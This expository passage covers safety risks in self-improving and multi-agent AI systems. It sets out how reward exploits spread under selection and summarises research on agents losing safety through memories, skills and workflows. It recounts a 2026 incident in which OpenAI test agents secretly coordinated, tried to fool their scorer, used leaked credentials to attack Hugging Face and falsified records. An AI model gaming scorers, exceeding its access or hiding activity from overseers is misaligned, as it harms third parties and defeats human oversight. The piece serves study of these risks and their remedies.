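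### Where sharing has helped

Copying works better once peers have had time to make progress. In another test, Jha and colleagues made each agent copy exactly four times, either during the first ten rounds or once in each quarter of the run. GLM populations that spread out their copying had a final accuracy 2.4 percentage points higher than those that copied early, and 3.0 points higher than those whose agents worked alone. When copying was spread out, 96% of the copied files differed from the one all agents had started with, compared with 79% when agents copied early. GPT-OSS showed a similar pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant. These accuracy comparisons do not hold cost equal.

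It can also help to have a fixed rule, rather than the language model, choose between revising a file and copying a peer's. With such a rule, populations used 76 to 78% fewer learning tokens than agents that each ran OpenEvolve alone, and their final accuracy was within about a point. At equal cost, GLM populations that made this choice at random scored 1.6 points higher than those running OpenEvolve alone. This is the study's best evidence for a gain from peers, though Jha and colleagues did not correct it for the many comparisons they made. A rule that favored successful peers had no clear advantage over random choice, perhaps because good files spread so quickly that all the peers soon had similar scores.

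Whether sharing helps also depends on the task. Sharing helped in financial analysis, which agents could divide into parts, and in SwarmWorld, where they had many devices to maintain. It also appears to have helped CORAL's agents. In all three cases, a coordinator, a simulator or a scorer checked the work, so agents did not have to rely only on one another's judgment.

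## 2025 to 2026: how exploits and unsafe habits spread when nobody reviews each cycle

Agents that copy the best performer also copy its faults. If the top scorer cheats on the test or ignores safety rules, the agents that copy it will tend to do the same, even though nobody chose that trait. Without a reviewer, how far the trait spreads depends on how much it helps agents get copied and whether anything removes the agents that have it.

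### The Price equation

George Price published a general equation for this in 1970. Let z be the amount of some trait in an agent, w the number of copies the agent leaves, and Δz the average difference between its copies and itself. In one cycle, the population's average trait z̄ changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

where w̄ is the average number of copies. The first term is *selection*. It is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies, whether or not anyone wants the trait. The second term is *transmission*, which covers changes between an agent and its copies. *Price’s equation for neural networks* draws an analogy between the selection part and the training of a single network.

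Suppose 5% of agents carry a scorer exploit, and carriers leave 1.5 times as many copies as the rest. If z is 1 for carriers and 0 for the others, the selection term is 2.3 percentage points, so the carriers' share rises to 7.3% after one cycle. Each cycle multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 1.5. After ten cycles, the ratio has risen from 1:19 to about 3:1, so about 75% of the population has the exploit.

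If an audit removes a fraction a of the carriers before each round of copying, the ratio changes by a factor of 1.5 × (1 − a) instead. The exploit becomes less common only if the audit removes more than a third of carriers every cycle.

| Carriers removed each cycle | Share after 10 cycles | Share after 20 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 99% |
| 20% | 25% | 67% |
| One-third | 5% | 5% |
| Half | 0.3% | 0.02% |

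The greater the carriers' advantage, the larger the share of them the audit has to catch. If carriers leave three times as many copies as other agents, the audit has to remove more than two-thirds of those copies.

This example assumes a large population, a constant advantage and faithful copying. In practice, a single carrier's line can die out by chance. If each carrier leaves a Poisson-distributed number of copies with a mean of 1.5, this happens about 42% of the time. Shared memory helps the exploit spread, through the transmission term. If 2% of the honest agents pick up the exploit from shared notes in the first cycle, its share rises by a further 1.9 percentage points, almost as much as selection adds.

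The riskiest assumption is that the audit will stay equally good at catching the exploit. Suppose it removes half of the agents that carry the ordinary version but only 20% of those that carry a disguised one. The ordinary version then dies out and the disguised one spreads. Similarly, Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved to stop copying themselves in his test environment.

### Safety loss in single agents

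Most experiments on unsafe self-improvement follow one agent at a time, so they mainly concern how a bad habit arises and persists. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use *misevolution* to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended harm, and they look for it in four parts of an agent.

Absolute-Zero models write their own coding problems and train on solving them. All the models tested became less safe, and in two longer runs safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. Safety declined even though the data the models wrote contained nothing explicitly harmful.

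A coding agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and saved strategies to its memory. It refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests before this, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt. The baseline agent had no memory, so some of the drop might have come from adding any long prompt full of coding advice, regardless of what the agent had learned.

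In another test, a simulated customer-service agent whose only feedback was a rating behaved safely for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. By round 60, its safety had fallen sharply.

In tests by Shao and colleagues, agents built a tool for one task and reused it in a second, riskier one. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the 25 cases ended unsafely. This is weak evidence about self-improvement, because the researchers report no comparison with agents that wrote new code for the second task.

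A search method called AFlow spent 20 rounds looking for the agent workflow, or sequence of steps, that scored best on coding problems. The agent refused 36.3% of harmful requests with the original workflow and 5.6% with the winning one. The winning workflow, which looked harmless, wrote three answers and chose among them. The choosing step favored more detailed answers, and a more detailed answer to a harmful request can do more damage.

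Only the workflow test used a selection loop, which scored variants and picked a winner. The score measured only coding ability, so a workflow could stop refusing without lowering its score.

### Skills learned from bad work

An agent can also keep an unsafe procedure after the person who asked for it is no longer involved. Suppose a user asks an agent to write a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and to save the script as the team's standard. Weeks later, somebody else asks for the standard setup, and the agent follows the saved instructions. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, call this *skill misevolution*, which requires the agent to write the unsafe procedure into a skill, retrieve that skill later and follow it.

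The researchers tested four agents, each with up to six methods of updating skills, for 21 combinations in all. Every combination used the same language model. Each of the 25 episodes had 21 tasks. An attacker wrote nine of them, nine were related but harmless, and the last three were harmless tasks in a new session. The researchers erased everything between tasks except the agent's skill library.

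All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. Agents that couldn't update their skills caused almost no harm. When harmless tasks replaced the attacker's tasks, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. The experiment therefore mostly shows what happens when agents learn from malicious requests, whereas Shao and colleagues' agents became less safe through ordinary work.

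In two combinations that the researchers studied more closely, three malicious tasks were enough to more than double the rate of harm, from 16.0% to 35.3%, and nine raised it to 41.3%. When the malicious tasks came first, more tasks followed the bad update, and agents caused harm on 40.7% of the harmless tasks during learning, compared with 19.8% when the malicious tasks came last. The same would probably happen in a population, because an unsafe skill in an early ancestor reaches more descendants than one that appears late.

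In 12 of the 15 combinations that caused harm in the new session, agents also completed more of the new tasks than agents without skill updates. A loop that selected for completed tasks would have favored those 12. This link between harm and task completion is the positive covariance that the selection term requires, although nobody in this experiment copied the agents.

### From one agent to many

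Researchers have measured the spread of exploits through copying most directly in program search, where one trick could take over all the top places in a run. There is less evidence about the spread of unsafe behavior. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, warn that one compromised agent can pass harmful content to others through a shared memory or its offspring, but they base this on earlier studies and did not measure it in a population. Their own case study covers two agent frameworks. In the one designed around self-improvement, harmful content consistently survived into later sessions, and the built-in security scanner stopped very little of it.

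Every skill file in one of Jha and colleagues' populations could trace back to a single early revision, and an unsafe revision might spread as widely if it raised the score. But an agent that can see a bad skill doesn't necessarily use it, as the drop from 21 combinations to 15 shows. Shared memory can also carry corrections, such as the warning that led one of the 936 research agents to withdraw its study.

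### Must a closed society of agents become unsafe?

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post and reply to one another. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that a society of agents can't keep improving itself, remain isolated from people and stay as safe as it was at the start. Their proof goes roughly as follows:

1. An ideal distribution π* gives each possible output the probability it should have under human standards of safety. The society's actual distribution is P, and its lack of safety is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, D = Σ π*(z) log(π*(z) / P(z)), summed over all outputs z. D is large when outputs that should be common are rare.
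2. In each round, the agents train only on N outputs that they produced themselves. No new information about π* comes in, so the amount the society holds cannot increase.
3. A safe behavior that makes up a share p of the outputs is missing from the sample with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is 1/N, this is about 37%.
4. If a behavior and everything similar to it are missing, training makes the behavior less likely.
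5. Rare safe behaviors therefore fade, and D grows.

Step 2 rules out an increase in information, but the amount could stay the same. The conclusion also depends heavily on step 4, which is an assumption. A network that still practices refusing one kind of request may keep refusing others it hasn't seen for a while. Rare unsafe behaviors also drop out of a sample as easily as rare safe ones, so sampling alone gives no reason to expect harm to increase.

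D also counts a loss of variety as a loss of safety, so it would be enormous if every agent repeated the same harmless sentence forever. The society could also start with a fixed checker that deletes unsafe outputs before each round of training. If the checker counts as part of the initial state, the society would still be isolated by the paper's definition, because the checker brings in no new information after the start. Wang and colleagues themselves propose a checker with fixed rules as a remedy. Their formal conclusion, that isolated self-improvement "typically" degrades safety, is also milder than their headline claim.

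The paper's examples from Moltbook are striking, but it doesn't count how common they were or compare them with earlier behavior. Agents developed a made-up lobster religion, cheered a post that called for AI autonomy, and repeatedly answered a call to overthrow humanity with the same bland compliment. People also set up Moltbook's agents and give them instructions, so the site is not isolated, and an agent that reads a post doesn't retrain its model on it.

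Wang and colleagues' experiment is better evidence. They ran two kinds of self-improving system for 20 rounds with the small model Qwen3-8B. In the version that retrained the model, answers to 50 dangerous requests, altered to get past its refusals, became more harmful, with the average score rising from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Answers to factual questions also became less accurate. The version that stored summaries of discussions became unsafe more slowly but lost accuracy faster. The experiment shows that safety can decline in such loops, but 20 rounds with one model aren't enough to show that it always will.

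In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, a small test by Zhong (2026) suggests that closed loops can drift in many directions. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, and chose its own reward for each answer. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but each used one of two ways of asking for the reward. Some models came to claim feelings, some took on new identities, and one praised its own answer as "a full Band 10/10". Zhong calls it a toy project, and it did not measure safety.

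### Which traits reinforcement learning favors

Selection also happens inside the training of a single model. Reinforcement learning makes a model's better-scoring attempts more likely. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an approximate rule for one update:

Δπ(τ) = η π(τ) f(τ) + noise

where π(τ) is the current probability of an attempt τ, f(τ) measures how strongly the rewards favor it and related attempts, and η is the step size. Biologists use an equation of this form, the *replicator equation*, for competing types in a population.

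Suppose two strategies have the same f, but the model uses one in 20% of attempts and the other in 1%. The common strategy gains twenty times as much probability in the next update. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer" and uses it to argue that the model's habits before reinforcement learning matter. A rare honest strategy may never catch up with a common exploit, even if both earn the same reward.

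Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. One such pressure might be the variety of the training tasks. These measurements could test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

Suppose a developer can run 1,000 updates. If all of them use one environment, every update can reinforce a trick that works only there. If the developer spreads them over 100 environments, only about ten updates can reinforce each local trick, but all 1,000 can reinforce a general strategy such as working out what the grader wants and providing it. They can also reinforce honest habits, such as testing one's code. Varied training would therefore discourage narrow exploits without necessarily making the model safer. This reasoning concerns changes to one model's weights, and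 whether it also holds for populations of agents with fixed models is a separate question.

### Does selection favor selfish AI?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied evolutionary reasoning to the whole AI industry in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in how much each variant spreads. AI development meets all three conditions, because developers try many designs, build new systems from old ones and keep those that succeed.

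Hendrycks argues that competing companies and armies will hand more control to whichever AIs get results, including AIs that deceive people or gain power. He calls an AI "selfish" if it spreads at others' expense, whatever its motives. Animals often cooperate with relatives or with partners who return favors, but Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people from AIs that are unrelated to them and no longer need their help.

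A developer who controls the whole loop can choose the selection pressure and discard every dishonest agent, much as fox breeders selected for tameness. This requires a score that tracks what the developer wants. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that selecting for more of a trait improves the intended result if that result depends only on the trait and never falls as the trait increases. Outside those conditions, selection can improve a proxy while the real result gets worse.

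Even a well-meant reward can favor odd behavior. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a lineage whose members all face the same situation in each generation, such as whether to send a document or withhold it. In a simple case, only members that choose the rewarded action leave copies. If sending is rewarded 70% of the time, a lineage that always sends dies out the first time withholding is rewarded. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one whose members each choose at random, with a 70% chance of sending, even though always sending would earn the reward more often.

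Hendrycks's argument is stronger for competition between developers, where no single designer chooses the selection pressure. A company that discards its best-performing agents over safety concerns may lose customers to one that keeps them. But none of the experiments described here found agents that had evolved to spread themselves. The agents in these experiments became less safe mostly because the score ignored safety, and a developer can change the score.

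### Remedies that researchers have tested

Scoring agents on new tasks is the simplest check. In Hu and Tang's loops, using new questions removed the average bias in the reported gains. However, this check can't expose an exploit that also works on the new tasks. Some of the shortcuts that Anthropic's research agents found were of this kind.

A loop can also include a check on what an agent is about to pass on. Mao and colleagues' method, SafeEvolve, uses a language model to find and delete unsafe steps in each new skill. When an agent later chooses skills, the system ranks them by usefulness and risk and retires any that repeatedly lead to harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, keeps a repaired skill only if it still works on a few harmless tasks. The table shows results in the new session for one agent, averaged over two methods of updating skills.

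| Protection | Tasks that retrieved an unsafe skill | Tasks with harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Same controls, using only usefulness | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw (fixed security rules) | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve had the least harm, but it beat SecureClaw by only one task out of the 150 in each row, and SecureClaw's agents completed far more work. SafeEvolve's clearer advantage is that its agents retrieved far fewer unsafe skills, which would matter if other agents inherited the library. It also cut the share of new skills that were unsafe by about half, from 37.4% to 18.8%. Removing half of the carriers would stop the exploit in the earlier example, but not an exploit whose carriers each leave more than two copies on average.

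Shao and colleagues tried adding instructions to the prompt. When told to treat its memories as references rather than rules, the coding agent refused 66.9% of harmful requests, up from 54.4% but far below its original 99.4%. A similar instruction raised refusals in the AFlow workflow from 5.6% to 13.1%. Asking agents to check outside software before turning it into a tool worked much better. One model's refusals of malicious code rose from 7.3% to 69.0%, although it still accepted almost a third.

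A short round of safety training did little for an Absolute-Zero model that had already trained itself. Its share of safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. A single round doesn't show what regular retraining during self-improvement would do. Wang and colleagues suggest periodically resetting the model to a safe earlier version, but they did not test this.

Filtering can also fail when new models learn from the outputs of old ones, as XLand's agents did. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits in a version of Gemini, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived test. They traced both largely to the teacher model that had written the training examples. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the examples did not remove the traits, but having a different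 teacher answer the same prompts did. The equivalent in a population would be to build the next generation from a different ancestor.

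## July 2026: OpenAI agents that organised without permission

CORAL's agents shared their results because people had given them a folder for it. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and intended each one to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate. In five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to fool the test's scorer, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

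METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research investigated how the agents had worked together. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on the same day. The agents misused shared services and exploited leaked credentials and security flaws to reach one another, the internet and Hugging Face's servers, and some of them falsified parts of their own records.

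### Tasks that nobody could solve

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a particular flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

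The agents rarely gave up. About 95% of them ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Some had budgets large enough to work for days. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents that could reason for longer were more likely to use the message board. One agent had already concluded that its task was impossible when it noticed others using the same service. Late on July 8, it posted a request for ideas.

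| Time since the first message | Agents on the board | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 53 | 1,188 |
| 6 hours | 76 | 1,953 |
| 5 days | About 1,200 | More than 70,000, including files |

Some of this growth came from new batches of agents that OpenAI launched on July 10 and 11. Even at the end, only a small minority of the agents in the test had used the board. The investigators' main set of transcripts covers only agents that used the board, so it can't show why most agents never did.

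### One mistake shared by everyone

Within hours, on the first night, the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret string for any task, and one agent confirmed that the method worked. OpenAI's scorer checked only the string, so the agents could have submitted it for a perfect score and stopped there.

But some agents had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether the agent used the intended flaw. They concluded that a model would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the string another way. Agents that had already seen their string called themselves "poisoned", and some warned newcomers not to look at theirs.

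Most of the activity on the board then went into making an illegitimate answer look legitimate, until the attack on Hugging Face began on July 11. The attack grew out of the same efforts. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 mentioned wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. A language model assigned these motives, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but agrees that the mistaken belief kept many agents attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right answer. It calls this a "failed metagame" because the work did not improve their scores.

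The agents received no score while they were working that could have corrected the mistake. Each run ended when its agent submitted an answer, so no agent could report back that the simple method had worked. The board's founder also passed the mistaken belief on to a later agent in its notes. Other agents may have reached it independently by reading the same paper.

### How the agents divided the work

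About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings, and it became the board's main coordinator. It noted "too many duplicate efforts" in its reasoning and sent out hundreds of assignments. Agents that accepted one often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that came directly or indirectly from this coordinator.

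The agents on the board were still far from having a single chain of command. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% on July 11, when other agents started directing the attack.

The agents also made rules. Some jobs had an "owner", and agents used "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a plan. In one team, a file that everyone depended on disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up what the team had done in an earlier emergency, then announced a countdown to restoring the file. Nobody objected, so it went ahead, and the owner later thanked it. Another agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan before carrying it out. OpenAI also quotes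 an agent complaining that another agent's programs were blocking its work and that requests to pause them had gone unanswered.

Useful habits took time to spread. An agent set up a personal mailbox on July 9, but no agent ever used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently. The first clear case of an agent copying the practice from a peer came roughly eight hours after that. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on July 13, agents began signing important messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, although at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

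### Agents that risked their own score

Some experiments could end the run of the agent that tried them. In one case, an agent agreed to a risky test, promised to report back and went silent. Over the next ten minutes, other agents concluded that the loss was permanent and told everyone not to repeat the test.

The coordinator had other agents recruit volunteers, especially those with little budget left. One reluctant agent was told that it had nothing to lose because it was already "poisoned", and that its result could save "hundreds". The belief that it was poisoned was false, but it made helping seem like little sacrifice. Some agents, however, gave up real chances of success, and many shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that left the searching to others, the behavior that causes trouble in Rogers's paradox. Training may explain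 this, since OpenAI had rewarded the main model for working with other agents.

The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) criticizes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for writing that agents "sacrificed" themselves and felt frustrated. The agents also used the word "sacrifice", but they had learned their vocabulary from people, so their use of the word isn't evidence that they had feelings. The messages do show that agents gave up their own runs after other agents asked them to.

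Peers also weakened agents' objections to the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for several hours joined the attack. Many recognized that it was outside their task, and one justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". Another held back from unauthorized harm until a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part. When one agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first obeyed. At most six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

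### A shared memory without a selection loop

The board was a shared memory for agents that had different tasks but the same reason to fool the scorer. No rule copied the agents that did well or replaced those that did badly, so the board was closer to the planned sharing among research agents than to the spread of exploits by selection.

Some of what the agents made outlasted them, although the investigators did not study inheritance between generations. A later wave of agents found the board after July 13 and adopted the practice of signing messages. According to OpenAI's technical report, on July 19 agents running a different model used material that earlier agents had left.

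Selection may have played a part earlier, during training. OpenAI found that agents had been leaving one another notes since May, in training runs where it had not allowed them to communicate. In one run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit began with training on permitted teamwork and that rewards then reinforced it. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service that held the first message board, which erased the messages. This would not have removed a habit learned in training, and agents had a new board within about two days of the test restarting.

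It is unclear how much the agents gained from working together, because there was no comparison group of isolated agents with the same compute. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached technical milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, but they say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The group never found a general way past the scorer it had imagined, while an agent that knew the string and hadn't read the paper could have submitted it and passed.

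### AI agents as investigators

The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices to study transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, so they may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them deliberately.

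The scale of the activity is better established than the agents' motives. The analysis agents traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to a likely sender. Accounts of individual agents depend more on how a language model interpreted their reasoning.

OpenAI also decided which dates the investigation covered, and nearly all the evidence comes from July 7 to 13. The investigation did not cover the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

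### Warning shot or engineering failure?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Its technical report describes an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from peers coincided. The test ran without many of the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. In a later experiment, adding the standard ChatGPT harness and instructions reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

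However, OpenAI improved that monitoring with the incident in mind, and an alert helps only if people act on it. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents using a message board. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and an improvised board, and decided they didn't need to stop the run.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, takes a much darker view, speaking for herself and not for METR. She says that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such a group might then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. She notes that these agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from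 people. Her concern about what a more secretive group could do is reasonable, but "halfway" is an impression, and one incident can't show how large the next jump will be.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, rejects this kind of interpretation in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*. She says that basic engineering practice would have prevented the incident, and that talk of autonomous machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility. Better isolation probably would have stopped the agents, but the lack of it doesn't explain why so many of them organised once they had the chance.

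In *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, an essay written with AI assistance, Rao takes a position in between. Rao argues that the agents clearly made their own plans and, to some degree, organized themselves, but that nothing shows they invented a goal of their own. They were still trying to pass the test. This view fits the evidence best, although some agents came to put the group's projects ahead of their own tasks.

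### When parallel agents are not independent

OpenAI's test relied on each run being a separate attempt. Runs can stop being separate if there is any place where one agent can write and another can read, even if it exists only to supply software. Closing one such place may not be enough, since the investigators found agents communicating in several others.

Hidden contact between agents can have a large effect on a measurement. When averaged, 1,200 runs whose results have a correlation of just 0.1 are only about as informative as 10 independent runs. Hidden contact would also distort a comparison between agents that share and agents that supposedly don't. Sharing would seem to add less than it does if the "independent" agents were secretly exchanging useful discoveries, and more if they were passing around a mistake like the one about the scorer.

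Researchers can reduce this risk by checking where each agent can write and by searching transcripts for signs of contact. Some correlation between agents would remain even if they were perfectly isolated, because agents that run the same model can read the same paper and misjudge the scorer in the same way without exchanging a message.
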